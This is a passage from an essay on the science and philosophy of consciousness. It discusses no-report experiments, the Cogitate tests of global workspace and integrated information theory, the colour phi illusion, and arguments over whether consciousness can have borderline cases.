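There is also a problem that better ratings can't solve. Beauny and colleagues point out that someone who chooses "brief glimpse" may be dimly aware of an image, or she may be fully aware of an image that is itself dim. A person looking at a hill through mist can be entirely aware of a hazy outline. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that people's ratings reflect how aware they are multiplied by how clear the content is, with both measured from 0 to 1. Then

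0.3 × 1 = 1 × 0.3,

so slight awareness of a sharp image gives exactly the same rating as full awareness of a faint one. Beauny and colleagues assume that awareness itself is all-or-none, because they think being conscious of more is different from being more conscious. This is a reasonable distinction, but they adopt it as a starting point and don't claim that their data establish it.

The same problem affects the theory that colours enter awareness gradually. Awareness of a colour may grow by degrees, or people may become aware of a washed-out colour all at once. The numerical task may hide this difference, because a person can't report a washed-out "seven".

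### When nobody has to answer

Nearly all the evidence for ignition comes from people or animals who had to report what they perceived. If the options are "seen" and "not seen", a report is an all-or-none choice, and people begin preparing it as soon as they see the stimulus. The late brain response might therefore mark the decision about what to say. To find out, researchers have to make people aware of something they have no reason to report.

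Michael Pitts and colleagues (2012) had people watch for a change in a ring of discs while small lines in the background occasionally formed a square. About half didn't notice the squares at first. After the researchers asked about shapes in the background, everyone noticed the squares while still doing the ring task. When people were aware of the squares, there was a negative response at the back of the head, but the squares produced a P3 only in a later part of the experiment, when the task was to look for them. So people can be aware of a shape without producing a P3.

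Frontal activity may also depend on reporting. When each eye is shown a different pattern, people usually see one pattern for a few seconds and then the other. Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) used patterns that moved in opposite directions. People's eyes tend to follow the pattern they are seeing, so the researchers could track the changes without asking. When people didn't have to report the changes, much of the frontal activity that usually accompanies them disappeared.

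Sergent and colleagues tried to test for a switch without requiring a report after each sound. In a separate session, the same 20 people heard the same vowels while doing unrelated tasks, such as answering quiz questions. The P3 disappeared, but a different pattern of late activity remained until about 700 milliseconds, and its variability still peaked at intermediate volumes. When asked at random times what was on their minds, people chose "the sound" 19% of the time. The late activity predicted these answers better than chance.

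Sergent and colleagues concluded that the P3 reflects decisions and that the remaining activity reflects awareness. They suggest that when there is no task, a network they call a "global playground" shares information without putting it to any particular use, and that a task turns this network into a workspace by adding decision-making processes. If they are right, awareness is not just the information that drives decisions, because people are also aware of sounds that drive no decision, though those sounds are presumably available for one.

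The evidence that the playground is global is weak. Scalp recordings can't locate activity precisely, and Sergent and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent frontal activity may have spread from the temporal lobes, which handle sound. If so, the sudden change could be more local than workspace theory predicts. Asking people what was on their minds is also an imperfect test of awareness, because someone could hear a vowel clearly while thinking about dinner and would then answer "my thoughts".

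Cohen and his colleagues (2024) applied a similar approach to vision, hiding images with masks and increasing the delay before each mask in equal steps. People never saw the images at the shortest delays, saw about half of them at the middle one and always saw them at the longest. Whether or not people had to report what they saw, a brain response between about 250 and 300 milliseconds tracked this sudden change. Earlier responses grew steadily with the delay, and the late P3 appeared only when people had to report. So the sudden change seems to occur even without a report, but earlier than the P3, which workspace theorists had long treated as its signature.

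These experiments have their own limitation, which Block calls the "bored monkey problem". People with nothing to report still think about what they see, so any activity that remains may reflect those thoughts. They may also pay less attention to an image they don't have to report, and so be less aware of it. A response that disappears along with the report may therefore still have been part of awareness.

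### The Cogitate experiments

In 2025, the Cogitate consortium published the largest attempt so far to test workspace theory against integrated information theory, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*). Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene and Tononi, agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had magnetic recordings of their brain activity, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

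Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button when they saw one of two targets, such as a particular face or object. The researchers mostly analysed pictures that needed no response, especially those from categories that contained neither target. The experiment tested what the brain does while a person remains aware of something and when that thing disappears. Because everything was easy to see, it couldn't show whether faint things enter awareness gradually.

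Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Between the bursts, the brain would store the content without sustained activity. Of the patients' 655 electrodes in the relevant prefrontal areas, more than a hundred picked up a response when the picture appeared, but none of these showed the predicted pattern. The method was able to detect the pattern, since it found it in 10 electrodes elsewhere.

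The prefrontal cortex also seemed to carry too little information. Its activity let the researchers tell a face from an object about 70% of the time, even when neither mattered to the task. But they couldn't tell which face or object it was, and they found no reliable sign of which way a face was pointing, although the participants could plainly see this.

Integrated information theory did better in one respect, because some activity in visual areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did and carried information about its category throughout. The theory also predicted that these areas would stay synchronised with one another throughout the experience, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Information about which way a face was pointing also faded after half a second, while the face was still visible.

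The missing burst at the end matters most for the question of suddenness. When a blank screen replaces a face, a person's experience changes, and according to workspace theory the new content should enter the workspace. The theory's supporters had therefore predicted a burst at that moment. A defender could say that participants were waiting for the next picture and hardly noticed the old one vanish, which may be true. The result at least suggests that changes in what people see don't always produce ignition in the prefrontal cortex.

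Researchers can extract information about an image from the visual cortex of an anaesthetised animal, so finding information there doesn't show that anyone is aware of it, or that experience must occur in the back of the brain. The experiment also lacked recordings from single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

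### Red, then green

All of these experiments assume that a person becomes aware of something at a particular time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne (1992) argued that, on the scale of fractions of a second, there may be no such time.

Their best-known example is an illusion called colour phi, which Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied in the 1970s. A red spot appears for 150 milliseconds. After a gap of 50 milliseconds, a green spot appears a short distance away. People see a single spot that moves across and changes from red to green about halfway. Nothing moved, and the spot seems to turn green before any green light has reached the eye. The brain can't have had information about where the second spot would be, or what colour it would have, until that spot appeared.

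Dennett and Kinsbourne offer two accounts of what happened. In the "Orwellian" account, the person first experiences a red spot and then a green one, with nothing in between. Her brain immediately replaces her memory of this with a false memory of movement, much as officials in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrite old newspapers. In the "Stalinesque" account, her brain delays the experience until it has processed the green spot and made up the movement. The name refers to Stalin's show trials, which presented invented evidence as real.

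In both histories, she sincerely says that she saw the spot move, so her report can't show which history is true. Asking her to press a button as soon as she sees red doesn't help either. If she presses it before the green spot appears, a defender of the Stalinesque history can say that she reacted before she was conscious of the red spot, as people often do. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the two histories describe exactly the same brain activity and differ only in where they draw the line between what happens before experience and what happens after it. They conclude that there is no fact about which is true.

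They blame the apparent puzzle on what Dennett calls the Cartesian theatre, the idea that there is a place in the brain where everything comes together and consciousness happens. If such a place existed, we could ask when the red spot arrived there. They propose instead that many parts of the brain interpret the spots at slightly different times and keep revising their interpretations. Dennett compares these interpretations to drafts of a paper that circulate among colleagues before publication, so there is no single moment at which the paper "comes out". A person asked at different times what she saw may draw on different drafts.

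Critics reply that a fact can exist even if nobody can discover it. Perhaps the person did experience a stationary red spot for a tenth of a second and then forgot it. I think this reply shows that Dennett and Kinsbourne need more than the fact that reports can't settle what the person experienced. Their argument is stronger if awareness just is the effect of information on memory, speech and action, because these effects take time and don't all begin together. Someone who thinks experience is something more than these effects has no reason to accept that its timing must be equally indefinite.

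Dennett (2001) later compared consciousness to fame. He imagined a novelist who is about to become famous, with magazine covers and television interviews lined up, when an earthquake takes over the news. The novelist never becomes famous, because fame consists in what happens afterwards, such as people recognising and discussing him. Dennett thinks a content is conscious in the same way, by having wide and lasting effects in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache treat this "fame in the brain" as another description of global broadcasting.

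An author can still become famous overnight, without becoming famous at any particular minute. Similarly, activity in the experiment with masked digits diverged at about 270 milliseconds and peaked at about 370. That rise is short compared with the seconds for which people can think about the digit, but long compared with the gap between the red and green spots. Ignition could therefore be sudden without giving awareness an exact starting time. A workspace theorist who wants an exact time would have to choose a point during the rise and justify the choice.

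### A cue that comes too late

Later events can also affect how visible something seems. Sergent and colleagues (2013) showed people a faint striped patch on one side of a screen. After it had gone, a cue drew their attention to that side or the other. When the cue drew attention to the side where the patch had been, people judged the tilt of the stripes more accurately and rated the patch as more visible, even if the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch.

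The simplest explanation is that a trace of the patch remained in the visual cortex, and attention strengthened it enough to bring it into awareness. This fits Dehaene's idea of preconscious information. Lamme could say that people experienced the patch at once and the cue only helped them access the experience before it faded. These accounts resemble the Stalinesque and Orwellian histories, respectively, with a cue in place of the green spot. On either account, when the patch disappeared, it was not yet settled whether the person would be able to report the patch.

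Michael Herzog, a Swiss vision scientist, accepts that later events can change what people perceive but thinks awareness comes in definite steps. With Thomas Kammer and Frank Scharnowski (2016), he proposed that the brain processes information continuously and unconsciously for up to about 400 milliseconds and then produces a finished percept. The percept can represent movement and duration without unfolding over time, just as a person can read the words "a two-hour film" in under a second. In colour phi, the brain would analyse both spots before the person experienced either, so Herzog's account resembles the Stalinesque history.

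One piece of evidence comes from images that follow each other so quickly that people see them as one. If a red disc appears briefly and a green disc immediately replaces it, people see one yellow disc. Similarly, if the lower half of a line is shifted slightly to the left, and a line with the opposite shift immediately replaces it, people see a single line in which the two shifts largely cancel out. Scharnowski, Herzog and their colleagues (2009) found that a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex could make one shift or the other dominate, depending on when it arrived, even several hundred milliseconds after the lines. The brain must have kept some separate information about the two shifts until then, although people could report only the combination.

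Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Herzog (2019) tested the idea of steps more directly. They showed people a spreading series of lines, one of which had its lower half shifted slightly left or right. People saw the shift in the later lines too, even though those were straight. If two lines had opposite shifts, the shifts largely cancelled out, and people couldn't report them separately. This happened for lines up to 450 milliseconds apart, depending on the person. But two shifts close together in time did not combine if one came just before the end of this period and the other just after it.

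This result is hard to explain if the brain simply keeps revising its interpretation, because shifts closer together in time should then be more likely to combine. It suggests that the brain finishes one batch of information before starting the next. Dennett could accept this and still deny that experience begins when a batch is finished, since someone who saw each shift for an instant and then forgot it would give the same answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for steps in what people can report than for steps in what they experience.

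## Can it be indeterminate whether a state is conscious?

Suppose a violinist lets a note fade into silence. At first a listener definitely hears it, and eventually she definitely doesn't. There may be a last instant at which she hears it, or there may be a short period in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that she does. Timing her brain activity more precisely won't settle which is true, because people who disagree about whether such a period exists can agree about everything her neurons do.

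### Four meanings of "no sharp boundary"

The claim that awareness has no sharp boundary can mean that there is a line but nobody can find it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that when a man loses his hair one strand at a time, the loss of one particular hair makes him bald, though we can't know which. If the same is true of hearing, there is a last instant at which we consciously hear a fading note, but no experiment will ever identify it.

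The claim can also mean that the word is vague. English speakers have never agreed on how few hairs make a man bald. On this view, nothing about his head is hidden or indefinite, and people could end the vagueness by deciding that "bald" means having fewer than 1,000 hairs. Chin (2015) argues in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* that scientists could sometimes settle the meaning of "conscious" in a similar way, as different groups of biologists do with "species". This is hard to accept because, unlike with the cutoff for baldness, people expect research to discover whether octopuses are conscious.

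Or it can mean that consciousness comes in degrees, like the light from a lamp on a dimmer. At 3% of full power the lamp is dim, but it is definitely on.

Finally, there may be borderline cases in consciousness itself. If so, even someone who knew everything about the listener and had no doubts about what "conscious" means would find no fact about whether she was having an experience at that moment.

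People who call consciousness "a matter of degree" often don't say whether they mean that experiences vary in intensity or that "this state is conscious" can be partly true. If a lamp is at 30% of full power, "the lamp is on" is still completely true. Similarly, it could be completely true that someone is having a faint experience. Now suppose English allows any cut-off for "bald" between 1,000 and 2,000 hairs. A man with 1,300 hairs is bald by 70% of these cut-offs, and some philosophers would say that "he is bald" is 70% true. In a borderline case of consciousness, it would likewise be indeterminate whether there is an experience at all.

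### Schwitzgebel's four options

In *Borderline consciousness*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2023) argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of experience. In a line of things from electrons through sponges, snails and lizards to people, either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp jump somewhere, or some things are borderline. These options cover every possibility, so anyone who rejects the first three has to accept the fourth.

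The argument resembles the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then removing grains one by one should leave a heap of a single grain. Schwitzgebel avoids this faulty reasoning by accepting that the two ends of the line differ, and he asks what happens in between.

Some philosophers deny that anything is conscious because they think the concept contains false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial. Schwitzgebel finds this very hard to believe and thinks it only postpones the question. These philosophers still need a word for whatever distinguishes the pain of a pinch from the unnoticed adjustments that keep a walker upright, and that property must have either a sharp boundary or borderline cases.

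Panpsychists think everything is conscious, down to electrons, but they still need to say which collections of particles have an experience of their own. Three particles form seven collections, and each particle belongs to four of them. With n particles, each belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ collections. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so the number of collections that include any one of them has more than 10⁷⁹ digits. A panpsychist who doesn't want a separate experience in each of these collections again has to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

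The remaining option is a sharp jump from unconscious to conscious. Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that varies by small steps, such as how many processes receive a piece of information or how well an animal can learn. A defender of the jump can reply that water cools gradually and then freezes, and workspace theorists describe ignition in much this way. But water doesn't freeze instantly, and ignition takes tens of milliseconds, so a perfectly sharp line would have to be sharper than the brain process that is supposed to produce the experience.

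Freezing is also easy to recognise because many properties change together. Ice, unlike liquid water, can support a coin or bruise a toe. Schwitzgebel sees no evidence that so much changes every time consciousness begins. People dream in more than one stage of sleep, brain networks don't all change at once under anaesthesia, and a fetus doesn't change in every way at any single moment. If his opponent replies that consciousness switches on even when little else changes, then an enormous change in experience would make almost no difference to memory, attention or behaviour, and the usual evidence for consciousness wouldn't reveal it. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical, but his opponent has to claim that every transition is sudden.

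The jump from nonconscious to conscious might instead be tiny, just as someone with one penny definitely has money but can buy hardly more than someone with none. *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel's earlier summary of the argument, uses an example from Charles Siewert in which a person's visual field shrinks to a single grey dot and then the dot disappears. Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to say which animal has so little experience. A lizard sees a good deal, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably has more than a dot, and the same goes for ants and snails. Finding a system with so little experience would mean going down to things as simple as a thermostat, which would make almost everything conscious.

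This objection assumes that an animal's experience is about as detailed as its vision. But D.F. could turn her hand to match a slot whose angle she couldn't report, so good visual control of movement doesn't guarantee equally detailed awareness. A lizard with sharp eyes and almost no experience would be odd, but Schwitzgebel hasn't shown that one is impossible.

### Even the faintest experience is an experience

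Most people who try to imagine a borderline experience fail. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, who believe in such cases, illustrate the difficulty with Marcel, who is having tea and cake while remembering a bedroom from his childhood. If we take away the taste of the tea and cake, he still has the memory. If we take away most of the room, leaving only the flame of a night light, and then blur the flame until it might be a glowing coal, he is still experiencing something. If we remove that too, he is experiencing nothing. He never seems to be halfway between the two.

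Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares experience to a light. Experience may be dim, dreamlike or inattentive, but there is some experience unless it is "completely, totally, absolutely dark inside". He supports this with the claim that, for every vague word, some description of a borderline case will show anyone who fully understands the word why the case is borderline. For example, anyone who fully understands "tall" can see why a man is borderline tall from being told that he is 5 feet 10 inches.

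He then looks for a description that would do the same for "conscious". A physical description won't work if we can conceive of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but without any experience. Someone could understand every physical detail of the supposed borderline case and still coherently suppose that the creature had no experience. Descriptions of falling asleep or hearing a note fade don't work either, because they are compatible with a definite last moment of experience. Simon concludes that there can be no borderline cases. His argument requires only that zombies are conceivable, so materialists can't answer it just by showing that zombies are impossible.

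Michael Antony reached a similar conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). To conceive of borderline baldness, we imagine a series of heads with fewer and fewer hairs. Antony argues that we can't construct such a series for conscious states because we have nothing to vary. If we vary how an experience feels, every member of the series is already conscious. If we vary the number of active neurons, we rely on a theory of what consciousness depends on, which isn't part of our ordinary concept.

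In *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* (2014), Philip Goff argues that property dualists can't allow borderline cases of consciousness if vagueness is only a matter of language. Property dualists believe that experience is something over and above the physical properties of the brain, and many of them think that attending to an experience reveals what experience is. On the linguistic theory, a word is vague when we haven't decided between several precise meanings. If these dualists are right and "conscious" is vague in this way, we should be able to work out its rival precise meanings just by thinking, and we can't. Goff thinks this leads to panpsychism.

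### Why we might be unable to imagine it

Schwitzgebel replies that no one can meet the demand to imagine a borderline experience. Imagining what a state is like means imagining a definite experience, but a borderline state isn't definitely like anything. Similarly, someone who looks at a crowd through a filter that shows only definitely bald people will see no borderline cases, however many there are. He also compares his critics to a student who rejects the square root of −1 because she can't picture 3i sheep.

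Antony's argument may therefore show only that our understanding of consciousness is incomplete. Schwitzgebel points out that people in 1500 could talk about gold and living things without understanding what made something gold or alive. They might have thought that other metals shade gradually into gold and that life has a sharp boundary, when the truth is closer to the reverse. This is also a good reply to Simon, because a person in 1500 could have understood "alive" as well as anyone then did, and a full chemical description of a virus still would not have shown her that it was a borderline case.

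The philosopher David Papineau adds another explanation in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People imagine an experience from the inside by putting themselves in a state that resembles it. If the original is only borderline conscious, the resembling state will be too, so the attempt can be at best a borderline success. Geoffrey Hall has explored how vagueness might spread from consciousness to our knowledge of it. If it is indefinite whether a state is conscious, it may also be indefinite whether anyone knows what that state is like, and we shouldn't expect to find clear examples of borderline consciousness.

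We can at least describe a borderline case from the outside. Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing the neurons of a man, Dave, one at a time with silicon chips that do the same jobs. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) supposes for the sake of argument that experience has to be a pattern of brain activity. Halfway through the operation, it is indefinite whether Dave's head still contains a brain. So it is indefinite whether he is having the bright, loud experience he started with or none at all, and he is definitely not having any other experience, such as a dimmer one.

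These replies explain why borderline experiences would be hard to imagine if they existed. They aren't evidence that any do, and Schwitzgebel doesn't claim they are. His argument that such experiences exist depends on the physical basis of consciousness being gradual.

Papineau has also defended a kind of indefiniteness that doesn't come from being partway along a scale. In people, a certain kind of brain activity always accompanies a certain kind of information processing, so the word "conscious" may never have referred specifically to one rather than the other. He compares it to an Inuit word for whale oil when traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. There may be no answer to whether the old word applied to the new product. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether a robot that processes information exactly as we do is conscious. Antony disputed the argument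 in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006). Schwitzgebel also doubts it, because he thinks "conscious" refers to an obvious property that pains, sights and thoughts share.

### What a sharp line costs

Suppose that whether a content is an experience depends on how many of 1,000 brain processes receive it. If the line is sharp, a content that reaches 600 of them might be an experience, while one that reaches 599 is not. It is hard to see why the line would fall at 600 rather than at some other number.

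In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then experiences can't be complex brain processes, complex patterns of cause and effect, or even non-physical states that always accompany such processes. This would rule out the usual versions of almost every popular theory. Someone who finds one of those theories convincing can therefore conclude that the concept is either vague or mistaken.

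Dualists can more easily accept a sharp line, since on their view a law of nature could make experience begin at exactly 600. Perkins argues in a doctoral dissertation that strong forms of dualism rule out borderline cases. Chalmers shares the intuition that experience is either present or absent, but he rejects the idea that Dave's vivid experience could vanish when one neuron is replaced. He says that would require a discontinuity unlike any in the known laws of nature.

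The philosopher Michael Tye used to defend the view that consciousness has borderline cases but now rejects it, according to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a post by Schwitzgebel. One of his original examples was hearing a sound fade to nothing. He now says that the listener is conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence, so only the content of her experience changes.

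In a 2021 book, Tye argued that consciousness must be vague if it is physical, but can't be vague, because we can't conceive of a borderline case. To escape this paradox, he distinguished two elements. The first, which he calls consciousness*, is a simple, perfectly sharp property that has no content and belongs to every fundamental particle. The second is a representation "poised" to guide action and thought, such as a person's sight of a red apple. Rocks have no such representations. In his view, a person has experiences when consciousness* passes from her particles to her poised representations, much as a play may be elegant because its acts are elegant.

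But Tye admits that being poised is vague. Papineau takes him to mean that consciousness* is always either definitely passed on or definitely not, and objects that it would then be arbitrary which borderline representations received it. Schwitzgebel takes him to allow that some animals are borderline conscious, in which case the sharp element doesn't remove the borderline cases that Tye found inconceivable. On either reading, Tye gives every particle a new property without solving the original problem.

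Integrated information theory is committed to a sharp line and its consequences. According to the theory, a system is conscious only if it has more integrated information, Φ, than any system that overlaps with it. Suppose that each half of a brain has a Φ of 5.00 and the whole brain has 5.01. The whole is then one conscious subject, and the halves have no experiences of their own. If a tiny injury reduces the whole to 4.99, there are suddenly two subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it implausible that such a small physical difference could matter so much. A defender can reply that the theory at least specifies where the line is and gives a reason for it, and that intuition is a poor guide to such unfamiliar cases.

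### Degrees and levels

Doctors often speak of levels of consciousness, with coma at the bottom, the vegetative and minimally conscious states above it, and normal wakefulness at the top. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen (2016) argued that there is no such single scale. A dreamer may have vivid experiences but little control over her thoughts and no response to her surroundings. A patient who is barely awake may have few experiences but follow a simple instruction. Neither is higher overall until someone decides how much richness of experience should count relative to control. Bayne and his colleagues therefore proposed describing such conditions along several dimensions.

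They also doubted that one creature can be more conscious than another, since a sighted person is aware of more than a blind person but isn't more conscious. Andrew Lee (2023) replied that the usual objections to degrees of consciousness fail, and that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory of it is true. He thinks most theories imply that it does. On a broadcast theory, for example, a content that reached more of the brain could count as more conscious.

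Neither view settles whether there are borderline cases. Height comes in degrees, and being tall requires *enough* height, but nobody has fixed how much is enough. Brightness also comes in degrees, but a lamp is on if it gives out any light at all. Simon thinks "conscious" works like "on". On Schwitzgebel's view, it works more like "tall", because an animal needs enough information sharing, or enough of whatever consciousness depends on. Global workspace theory fits Schwitzgebel's view better, since even a jellyfish's nervous system passes a little information between its parts.

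### From creatures to single states

Most of these arguments are about whether a whole creature is conscious. *Why 'consciousness' means what it does* points out that being a conscious creature is different from being a conscious state, because conscious people have unconscious states too. If a creature is conscious when it has at least one conscious state, then a borderline creature must have borderline states, since a single definite experience would make it definitely conscious. But a person with a splitting headache is definitely conscious, and she might also have a borderline experience of the fridge humming. So showing that there are no borderline creatures wouldn't rule out borderline states.

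The number of subjects might also be indefinite. Luke Roelofs imagines joining two people's brains one connection at a time until there is only one subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe the two ends of a similar series. At one end, two aliens each have a million experiences of their own and share only the faint sound of a motor. At the other, they share a million experiences and each has only one of its own, a coloured dot. The first case looks like two subjects and the second like one that is very slightly divided. Somewhere between them, there may be no right answer about how many subjects there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also leave room for an exact fraction, such as 7/8 of a subject, which would be strange but not indefinite. Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, argues that materialism has an even odder result, with millions of conscious subjects wherever we thought there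 was one.

It is easier to accept that a state in an awake person could be borderline conscious than that a whole creature could be. Similarly, a lamp in a dark garden seems to be either on or off, but there needn't be an answer to whether a bush at the edge of its glow is lit. Simon mainly argues that it can't be vague whether a creature is conscious at a given time. Antony's argument also applies to single states, so anyone who accepts it has to say that each state is either definitely conscious or definitely not.

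Schwitzgebel suggests several states that might be borderline cases of consciousness, without insisting that any of them is. People usually see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before a mask covers it, and usually miss one shown for 30. At some durations in between, a person might be able to report the image in answer to one question but not another. If awareness means access, this is a borderline case, and few people would dispute that. If awareness means experience, the case is borderline only if experience depends on access or on something else that can be partly present. Other candidates are the feel of a shoe when the wearer isn't attending to it and half-formed expectations about what will happen next.

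Evidence of ignition makes borderline states less likely in some of these cases, because a signal that quickly either spreads or dies out spends little time in between. But this evidence applies mainly to faint stimuli that people are trying to detect. The driver who was thinking about her argument wasn't trying to detect the bend in the road, and information about it may have reached some of the processes that guide reasoning and speech but not others. If so, there may be no answer to whether she was aware of the bend, even if she forgot nothing and we knew everything about her brain.
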